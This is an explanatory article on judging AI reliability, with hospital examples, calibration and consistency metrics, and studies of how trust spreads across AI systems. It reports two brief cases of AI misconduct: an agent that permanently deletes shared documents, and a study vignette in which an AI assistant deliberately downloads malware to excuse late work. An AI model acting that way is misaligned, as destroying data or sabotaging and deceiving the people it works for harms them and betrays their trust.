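# Judging the reliability of AI: language models compared with classifiers, detectors and specialist models

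## The kinds of system that share the name AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do things people once thought needed human judgement, such as finding a tumour on a scan, forecasting a storm or answering a question in prose. Almost every system now sold as AI uses machine learning, in which engineers have a program adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing out rules for the task. But the systems learn from different material and produce different kinds of output, and checking whether they work requires different evidence.

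A hospital might run three systems that are all called AI. One scores screening mammograms to pick out the women most likely to have breast cancer. Another uses each inpatient's chart to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The third is a chatbot that doctors use to summarise records and draft letters. This hospital is a composite, but real ones come close. *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (Marks, 2026) describes how researchers at Zuckerberg San Francisco General ran an open-source model called Mirai on more than 4,100 screening mammograms. It rated 525 women as high risk, and they could have their results and any further imaging the same day. The city's health department, which runs the hospital, had put predictive models, radiology software and ChatGPT on a single list of "AI systems in use", which Raffin and Scarafia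 showed to the city's health commission in *Information Technology Update* (2024).

Mixtures of predictive and generative AI are common in hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US acute care hospitals used predictive AI within their records software in 2024. TechTarget's *Survey* reported that 31.5% of hospitals in the same year's survey were early adopters of generative AI, the kind that writes text.

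If the director of the composite hospital tells the board, "We trust AI," the meaning depends on the system. For the mammogram model, it could mean that the women ranked highest have cancer more often than the others. For the sepsis score, it could mean that an alert justifies sending a nurse to the bedside. For the chatbot, it could mean that a doctor may sign a summary without rereading the chart. Biopsies can settle the first claim but provide no evidence about the last. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare the situation to a world whose only word for bikes, trucks and spacecraft is "vehicle". People there argue over whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks.

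### Classifiers and ground truth

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels, usually by computing a score. Its developers start with pairs (x, y). The input x might be a patient's chart at a given hour. The ground truth y is the answer the developers accept as correct, such as whether that patient went on to develop sepsis. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its output f(x) comes as close as possible to y across the pairs it learns from, called the training set. A model with enough parameters could do this by memorising the training set, which would not help it with new patients. Developers therefore keep some pairs out of training, as a held-out test set, and test the finished model on those.

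The most widely studied sepsis score in American hospitals comes from Epic Systems, which makes records software. Its second version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which is a long series of small decision trees. Each tree consists of a few yes-or-no questions about the chart, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists inputs including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. The model produces a number from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives Epic's own count of its users in August 2025 as 731 hospitals.

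Higher scores mean a higher risk of sepsis, but the scale is not one of absolute probability, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A score of 30 therefore does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Each health system, rather than the model, sets the threshold that turns a score into "alert" or "no alert". Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so at those thresholds a patient who scores 30 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta.

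The ground truth also has to be constructed, because no single test shows that a patient has sepsis. Wong and colleagues applied a published definition to the records. A patient counted as a case if the chart showed a suspected infection (a culture of some body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, within set times) and a rise of two points or more on a standard scale of organ failure. Because this definition depends partly on what doctors ordered, even a very ill patient could not count as a case if nobody suspected the infection.

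Ground truth means the accepted answer, and it is only as good as the procedure that produced it. This applies even to breast cancer, where a pathologist can examine the tissue, because only women with a suspicious finding have a biopsy. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German screening study, counted a woman as a cancer case if the tissue confirmed it, and as healthy if further examination found nothing or if nobody recommended any. A woman whose tumour was missed by the radiologists and the software was therefore counted as healthy, so the 100% sensitivity reported for two radiologists plus software follows from the study's definitions.

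### Detectors and specialist models

A feature detector marks where a pattern occurs. Training one requires examples with locations as well as labels, or some other way for the model to learn the locations. For the system in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025), radiologists drew boxes around lesions, and the cancer labels came from pathology reports. The system outputs both boxes and a prediction for the whole breast.

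Transpara, the commercial product in the German study, combines the two functions in a similar way. It is a convolutional neural network, a design that passes small learned filters across an image. Its developers trained the version in that study on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with biopsy-proven cancer. It gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* describes how a look-up table then converts the highest region score into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination, which turns the detector's output into a classifier's.

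For example, in one of Lehnen and colleagues' cases, neither radiologist had flagged the screening mammogram of a 69-year-old woman. Transpara marked a region in the left breast, classed it as a mass and scored it 64. In that version of the software, any region scoring 60 or above gives the examination a 10, which sent the case to a panel of radiologists. They described the finding as a distortion of the tissue, not a mass, and the biopsy found an invasive lobular cancer. The software gave the right location but, by the panel's reading, the wrong description. Which of the two matters depends on whether a person or another program acts on the output.

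*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the makers set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall on each step. The exam score is therefore a ranking, and a 10 does not mean that cancer is nearly certain. Among the 1,223 German women whose mammograms scored 10, 102 had cancer, or about one in twelve.

Specialist models also learn mostly from known answers, but those answers are much more detailed than a label or a box. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns three-dimensional coordinates for its atoms, with a confidence estimate for each part of the chain. Its ground truth consists of structures that laboratories had measured. A weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a grid of points and returns the state some hours later, which can soon be checked against observations.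 Judging outputs like these requires measuring how far off they are and where, since a predicted protein can have an accurate core and a useless loop at one end.

### Language models

A large language model (LLM) is first trained on unlabelled text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that did come next. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Developers call this self-supervision because the text provides both the questions and the answers, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. To predict well,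 the model has to build an internal representation of language, which turns out to be useful for a wide range of tasks it wasn't trained for.

During this stage the ground truth is whatever the writer wrote next, so a false sentence on a web page is used as a target in the same way as a true one.

A second round of training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses. They then have people or other models compare its answers, and adjust its parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. In mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. When the model replies, it samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats, which is why the same question can get differently worded answers. If the surrounding software also lets the model run searches or other programs over many steps, the system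 is called an agent.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a language-model assistant at a European university hospital. It runs on Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before the model answers, a search step fetches passages from the patient's record, hospital documents and medical literature. A doctor might ask for a summary of a patient's earlier admissions and get several paragraphs back. In five months 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with the assistant, which shows how much it was used but not how accurate it was.

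Accuracy is harder to measure here than for the sepsis score, because no file of correct answers exists for "summarise this chart", and two good summaries may have almost no sentences in common. Developers hold back text to test next-token prediction, but a low penalty on that test is little help in judging whether a summary left out an allergy. Evaluators instead write sets of questions, often multiple-choice, meant to draw on general abilities. Wang and colleagues consider the link between such tests and real tasks "often quite tenuous".

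### Three ways of dividing the field

Wang and colleagues divide AI systems by whether the developer had a specific task in mind. Task-specific systems learn one mapping from inputs to known answers. General-purpose systems usually have billions of parameters and are trained only on the task that self-supervision requires. Under this division, an LLM later adjusted to make a single kind of prediction is still general-purpose, because the adjustment modifies an existing model rather than building a new one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the terms are unsettled; other writers use "foundation model" or "generative AI" for much the same group.

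Another division, between predictive and generative AI, is based on a system's output, but "predictive" is used in several senses. Chang and colleagues use it for statistics and machine learning that classify individuals or give them a risk score, with examples ranging from early disease detection to missed appointments. Wang and colleagues mention it as another name for task-specific systems in general. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly mean forecasts of people's lives, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Their complaint that predictive AI "often does not work at all" is about this narrower sense and does not cover tasks such as tumour detection.

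Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had earlier sorted AI into three groups by type of task, in the slides of a 2019 talk called *How to recognize AI snake oil*. Perception includes face recognition, speech to text and diagnosis from scans. Automating judgement includes spam filters, essay grading and the detection of hate speech. Predicting social outcomes includes predicting job performance and criminal reoffending. The groups differ in whether there is a ground truth, or correct answer, to check against. Perception tasks have one, such as whether two photographs show the same person. For judgement tasks such as detecting hate speech, reasonable people disagree about the correct answer. AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book* adds that social outcomes have no ground truth at the time of prediction, because the events haven't happened yet.

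Researchers can score forecasts after the events, but the records may contain only a proxy for what was forecast. Narayanan's example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. The data record arrests, so the tool predicts re-arrest, and part of its apparent accuracy may come from predicting whom the police will arrest. Narayanan called his grouping "incomplete & crude but useful", which seems fair. His judgements of how well each group worked are from 2019, but the reasoning about ground truth doesn't depend on them.

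Systems that are alike in one of these respects can differ in another. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, resembles chatbots in its training, because it learned from unlabelled text by filling in missing words. But it turns a passage into numbers instead of writing text, and developers typically add a small labelled training set to make it into a classifier. AlphaFold 3 has a narrow purpose, yet it produces structures by diffusion, the family of methods behind many image generators. Mirai and Transpara take the same kind of image as input, but Transpara checks for a cancer that is already present, while Mirai estimates risk from patterns that its developers linked to patients' outcomes.

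| System | Learns from | Built for one kind of task? | Returns | Narayanan's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis score | Labelled charts | Yes | A score | None; the future event is medical, not social |
| Transpara | Labelled mammograms | Yes | Regions and a score | Perception |
| Mirai | Mammograms linked to cancer outcomes | Yes | A risk estimate | Partly perception, partly a forecast |
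| AlphaFold 3 | Measured molecular structures | Yes | A generated structure | None |
| BERT | Unlabelled text | No | Numbers that represent text | Depends on the use |
| Chatbot | Unlabelled text, then instructions | No | Text | Depends on the use |

The last column doesn't place BERT or the chatbot clearly in one group because Narayanan sorted tasks rather than models. An employer can use the same chatbot for tasks in all three groups by asking it to transcribe an interview, grade the candidate's writing sample and guess how long the candidate will stay.

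### Two meanings of "specialist"

"Specialist AI" can mean a model trained for one domain and unable to do anything else, like AlphaFold. It can also mean a chatbot for lawyers or doctors, which is usually a general-purpose LLM with additions such as a search step, extra training on professional text or a set of standing instructions. The assistant in Yuksel's hospital has clinicians as users and medical documents to draw on, but its underlying model is the same Qwen3 that anyone can download. AlphaFold's record is not evidence of how reliable such an assistant is. The terms below distinguish the two kinds of system.

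| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Large language model (LLM) | A model that learns from very large amounts of text by predicting the next piece, then learns to follow instructions, and is usable for many tasks |
| Task-specific system | A system for one defined task; the collective name for classifiers, feature detectors and specialist models |
| Classifier | A model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a score |
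| Feature detector | A model that marks where a given pattern occurs in an image, recording or other signal |
| Specialist model | A model trained for one domain with a richer output than a label, such as a protein structure or a weather forecast; never a chatbot for one profession |
| Specialised LLM product | A product for one profession that runs on an LLM, such as a medical question-answering tool |
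| Agent | An LLM that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and software |

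## What it means to call a system reliable

A system is reliable if people can count on how well it performs a stated task under stated conditions. These details are easy to leave out. For example, "The sepsis score is reliable" does not specify the patients, the alert threshold, the software version or how many missed cases the hospital will accept, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

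Engineers define the word in much the same way. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an international standard's definition, in which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure" for a set period under specified conditions. Another international standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes in a draft, defines reliability only as "consistent intended behaviour and results". This is hard to test because it specifies neither a period nor conditions.

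In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools the system is meant for) and evidence gathered inside that envelope. When someone changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, the old evidence no longer holds for the affected parts, and they need new tests.

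A count of failures also means little without a record of how much the system ran. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Four companies logged 479 disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode rather than crashes. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. The rate per mile fell over the period for Cruise and Pony AI. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly, but its monthly counts varied more than chance alone would produce, and after allowing for this extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change.

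Language models make the engineers' definition harder to apply. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore measure behaviour that anyone can observe now, instead of estimating a probability of failure-free operation, and call this a "working operationalization" rather than a new definition. That seems right for comparing agents in general, but a hospital can narrow the task, say to summarising discharge letters with one version of one model, and then much of the engineers' definition applies again.

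### Accuracy, capability, determinism and trustworthiness

Average accuracy is the share of test cases a system gets right, so it depends on which cases are in the test. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten openly available language models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven clinical specialties. Llama-3.1-70B got about 80% right overall, but it scored 93% in clinical psychology and 34% in speech-language pathology, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A speech therapist who relied on the 80% would be badly misled. All ten models, large and small, scored between 27% and 35% in that specialty, so flaws in the questions or their answer key may partly explain the low scores.

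Capability is what a system can do at all. An agent that completes a booking on one attempt in five is capable of making the booking, but few people would want to depend on it. Evaluators of agents measure capability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, then pass@5 is 99.999% but pass^5 is only 59%.

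A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A tree model like Epic's sepsis score returns the same number for the same chart, even when that number is wrong. A chatbot that words a correct summary differently on each run isn't deterministic, but the doctor can use any of the versions. Language models are hard to make deterministic. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero wherever that was possible, but they still expected runs to differ because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests.

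Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and adds safety, security, accountability, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. A face-recognition system that correctly identifies protesters in all weather may be very reliable, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should use it.

### Measures for labels and scores

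Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the standard measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data come from 894 women who played no part in building it, of whom 434 had cancer. If surgeons treat a probability of 10% or more as high risk, the results are:

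| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates as high risk | 414 | 164 |
| Model rates as low risk | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right, here 710 of 894, or 79%. Accuracy counts both kinds of error the same, though 20 were missed cancers and 164 were recommendations of more extensive surgery for women who didn't need it.

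A different threshold would change all three numbers. Discrimination, which does not depend on the choice of threshold, is how well the scores separate cases from non-cases. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 means no ability to separate them and 1 means perfect separation. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

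The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be excellent even when the probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the probabilities would then be too low to justify advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

### Measures of confidence

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred tumours a 30% chance of being malignant, about thirty of them are. ADNEX was not well calibrated despite its high AUROC. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but the women had 434.

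The same measures work for a language model if "the answer was correct" replaces "the tumour was malignant". The confidence can come from the model's token probabilities, from asking the model how sure it is, or from asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree. Using the last method, Testoni and Calixto found that the smallest model they tried, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best discrimination but some of the worst calibration.

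The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, aₖ is the share of them that were right, and cₖ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right (65%). The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

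If the evaluator had put all hundred answers into one bin, the average confidence would have been 78%, the accuracy 74% and the ECE 0.04. The ECE is half as large for the same answers because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that binned estimates are biased and can miss some kinds of miscalibration altogether. One remedy, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adopts, is to use as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. An ECE is difficult to compare with any other if its binning method isn't reported.

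The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The score is proper, meaning a forecaster can't expect to do better by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is useful for comparing models on the same data but hard to interpret alone. If a model gives everyone the overall frequency p as their risk, its Brier score is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 if half the people have the condition and about 0.01 if one in a hundred has it, even though the model is no more skilled in the second case.

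Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 calibration metrics and points out that the word "reliability" can be confusing. Statisticians split the Brier score into three terms, and the one they call "reliability" measures calibration error, so a lower value is better. A weather forecaster who calls a model reliable may mean only that its percentages match how often the predicted events occur.

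### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor of *AI Snake Oil*, surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other dangerous industries judge their systems. They found the same four concerns under different names, and turned them into measures for agents. (When they applied the measures to 15 models, reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases.)

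The first concern is consistency: whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. For each task t, the evaluator runs the agent several times and records pₜ, the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If p is the agent's success rate on the task, the formula divides the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives (2p − 1)². Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and so few runs make the score somewhat too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0. They also check whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each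 run.

Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. To measure it, researchers reword the instructions, rearrange the data that the agent's tools return, or make some of the tools fail. The score is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. An agent that is 40% accurate both before and after scores 1, so the robustness score should be reported with the accuracy.

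Predictability is how well a system's confidence helps people anticipate its failures. Its measures are calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which is subtracted from 1 here so that higher is better.

The last dimension is severity of failure. Rabanser and colleagues call it "safety", which they define narrowly as how much harm follows when the system goes wrong. They describe two file-management agents that are both 80% accurate. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. To capture the difference, they use another language model to find rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount, and grade the severity of each as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations.

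Multiplying the rate of violations by their severity can give the same score for minor violations and a catastrophe. Four minor violations in a hundred tasks give 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and one catastrophe in a hundred gives 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. For the same reason, it is better to report the worst violations separately than to rely on the combined score. Aviation regulators set a separate target for catastrophic errors of one per billion flight hours.

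Pan and colleagues also apply all four dimensions to classifiers. For systems that act on the world or keep a memory, they add recoverability (whether people can stop and undo a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system over time).

### Two systems that are both 90% accurate

Suppose system A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while system B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both are 90% accurate. If consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the system's success rate on that task, A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task. B scores 1 on every task, because (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² both equal 1.

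A single task picked at random has a 90% chance of success with either system, so the higher score alone doesn't show which deserves more trust. That depends on whether anybody can recognise the failing tasks beforehand. If B is a document reader that fails only on handwritten pages, staff can give those pages to a person and rely on B for the rest. No such rule would help with A, because its failures are unrelated to the type of task. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a model that fails on "a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks", because its owners can debug it and put guardrails around it.

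Their case depends on B's failures being identifiable. If nobody knows which tasks B fails on, its consistency does harm, because a user who reruns a doubtful task gets the same wrong answer and may take it as confirmation. Rerunning a task does help with A. If its errors are independent, the majority answer from three runs is right 97.2% of the time. But this works only when a user can compare the answers before acting on them, so it doesn't help after an agent has already paid out a refund.

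Most real cases lie in between. Suppose B is given a hundred tasks, ten of which it would fail, and staff have a rough rule for spotting those ten. Using the rule, they hold back eight of the ten and, by mistake, nine of the ninety that B would get right. B then completes the other 83 tasks and gets 81 right, or 97.6%. This is about as good as A with three runs per task, but people have to do the 17 held-back tasks themselves.

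Accuracy limits how low the consistency score can go, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. A's 0.64 is the lowest score possible at 90% accuracy, and at 99% the lowest is 0.96, so the gap between the two kinds of system narrows as accuracy rises. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are well short of perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

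### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a cancer detector that never raises an alarm is used on 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a cancer. Its accuracy is 99% and its specificity is 100%. It is also perfectly consistent and robust, since no change to the image affects its output. If it assigns a 1% risk to every scan, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is only 0.0099. Only its sensitivity of 0% and its AUROC of 0.5 show that it can't distinguish scans with cancer from those without. Van Calster and colleagues observe that the rarer a condition is, the easier it is to beat a real model on accuracy by calling everyone low risk.

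The definition of reliability excludes this detector only if someone has stated the task. If the task is to find cancers, the detector fails whenever a cancer is present. Rabanser and colleagues say that a less capable system can still be highly reliable within its envelope. That is true of a tool that does a limited task well, but this detector doesn't do its task at all. Scores for consistency or robustness should therefore always be reported with a measure of whether the system does what it is for.

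Suppose a classifier is right about every patient except those in one group, 5% of the total, to whom it gives the same wrong answer every time. Its accuracy is 95% and its consistency is 1.0. This is the same case as system B, with people in place of tasks, and much again depends on whether staff can recognize the group. If the group is women with breast implants, staff can identify them and send their scans to a radiologist. The classifier may then be reliable for women without implants, and the claim has to include that condition. If nothing in the records marks the group, staff can't send its members elsewhere, and a claim that the classifier is reliable for all patients is false. Limiting the claim to women without implants makes it accurate but doesn't help women with implants, which is one reason NIST lists fairness separately.

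Such a group may not show up in overall figures. Suppose a model assigns a 30% risk to everyone in two groups of equal size, and the true rates are 20% in one and 40% in the other. The average rate is 30%, so the calibration looks perfect although the risk is wrong for both groups. Lane describes a diagram that splits each confidence bin into groups to expose this cancellation. NIST similarly suggests breaking accuracy down by segments of the data. Both methods work only if somebody has recorded the characteristic that distinguishes the groups.

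The last case is a model that is usually right but whose confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that reports about 70% confidence in every bug it flags, real or spurious. If 70% of its reports are correct, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but a programmer still can't tell which reports to check. The table compares two invented models that each answer 100 questions. The flat model gives 90% confidence to every answer. The varied model gives 97.5% confidence to 80 answers, of which 78 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 20, of which 12 are right.

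| | Flat model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC of its confidence | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Expected accuracy on the other 80 answers after a person takes the 20 least confident | 90% | 97.5% |

With the flat model, the person has to pick the 20 answers at random, so the remaining answers are no more likely to be correct than before. The model can still count as reliable for a task where one error in ten is tolerable and someone reviews every answer. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable where nobody checks its output before it takes effect.

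## What one AI system's failure shows about another

The measures above describe one system doing one stated task. People seldom have such figures for the system they are judging, so they often rely on what they have seen of others. A doctor who catches a chatbot inventing a reference may start to ignore sepsis alerts. A hospital board that is happy with its mammogram software may approve a chatbot after asking few questions. Whether one system's record is good evidence about another depends on what the two have in common.

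### Why "AI" may be too coarse a category for trust

The argument against trusting or distrusting AI as a whole starts from the premise that one system's failure is evidence about another only to the extent that they share causes of failure. If a car's brakes fail because of a faulty part, that is a reason to suspect every car with that part, but not cars that use a different one.

The argument adds the factual premise that systems called AI often share few causes of failure. A sepsis score can miss a patient because the hospital set the alert threshold too high, whereas a chatbot that leaves an allergy out of a summary has no such threshold. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, write that the term "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies". If both premises hold, a single verdict on AI will be wrong for most of the systems it covers.

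Suppose one AI system in five fails half the time and the rest fail 5% of the time. The expected failure rate of an untested system is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%, but no system fails at that rate. Assuming 14% for every system overestimates the risk from the reliable ones and greatly underestimates the risk from the others.

Now A fails at its first task. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is bad rises from 20% to 0.10 / 0.14, or 71%, and A's expected failure rate rises to 37%. Let s be the probability that B must share A's status as good or bad, for instance because both run on the same model. Otherwise, B's status is independent of A's. Then:

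B's expected failure rate = s × (A's updated rate) + (1 − s) × 14%

| Link between A and B | A fails once | A succeeds once | A is certainly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| B must share A's status (s = 1) | 37% | 10% | 50% |
| B may share it (s = 0.3) | 21% | 13% | 25% |
| Independent (s = 0) | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The last column shows the limit of what studying A can reveal about B. With s at 0.3, even if we were certain that A is bad, B's expected failure rate would rise only to 25%, and the only way to learn more would be to test B. The table also shows that a failure is stronger evidence than a success. Bad systems fail ten times as often as good ones but still succeed about half as often, so one success is only weak evidence that a system is good. People who react more strongly to failures than to successes are therefore not necessarily biased.

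### How people generalise from one system to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on how far people generalise from a failure. In Study 1a, 205 people read a version of a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In one version an algorithm had made the decision, and in the other a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing such calculations for Kentucky was to get them wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

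In Study 2, 502 people took a 16-question test of their knowledge of AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalised from the algorithm's failure as much as low scorers. The perceived similarity of the algorithms statistically accounted for most of the gap in generalisation between algorithms and humans.

Study 3 tested this explanation by telling some participants that states used different contractors, whose algorithms therefore had very little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who were not told this. Their rating no longer differed reliably from the 4.45 given to a second person. The message came close to telling participants what to conclude, so the result is weak evidence about how they would respond to ordinary product information. But it counts against a general dislike of algorithms as the explanation, since that dislike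 should have kept the rating high. The lower rating is also consistent with the argument above, which supports generalizing less between systems that share few causes of failure.

These studies compared algorithms doing similar work, such as calculating benefits in two states. They did not compare chatbots with classifiers, so they don't show whether a chatbot's invented reference makes doctors distrust a sepsis score. It is also hard to say how mistaken the participants were, because two states might well buy from the same supplier. Longoni and colleagues, however, think such systems are unlikely to be alike, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own.

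Spillover has also appeared in experiments with less similar systems. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) gave people several tasks with help from different algorithms. Poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to the summary by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

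The spillover extends to moral judgements. In an experiment reported in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 684 people read about an office assistant called Ezal, described as either an AI or a human. In the version with misconduct, Ezal deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for late work. This made participants think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but no worse of humans in general when Ezal was a human. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because people have met thousands of humans and far fewer AIs, so one more example should change their view of AIs more.

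Dai, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between AI and human errors in the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026). They attribute it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, whereas Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that AI systems are all alike. Both beliefs could contribute, since a person who thinks AI can't learn has a reason to expect the same mistake again.

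### Trust carried from one task to another

People also generalise between tasks within one system. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that they do this by assuming that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. In the study, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, and they lowered their estimate of its ability more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the finding is about how people judge AI.

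This habit can produce too much trust as well as too little. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between a person and the AI. People were better at the easy problems (78% right, against 66% for the AI) and the AI was better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so it was best to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a black box.

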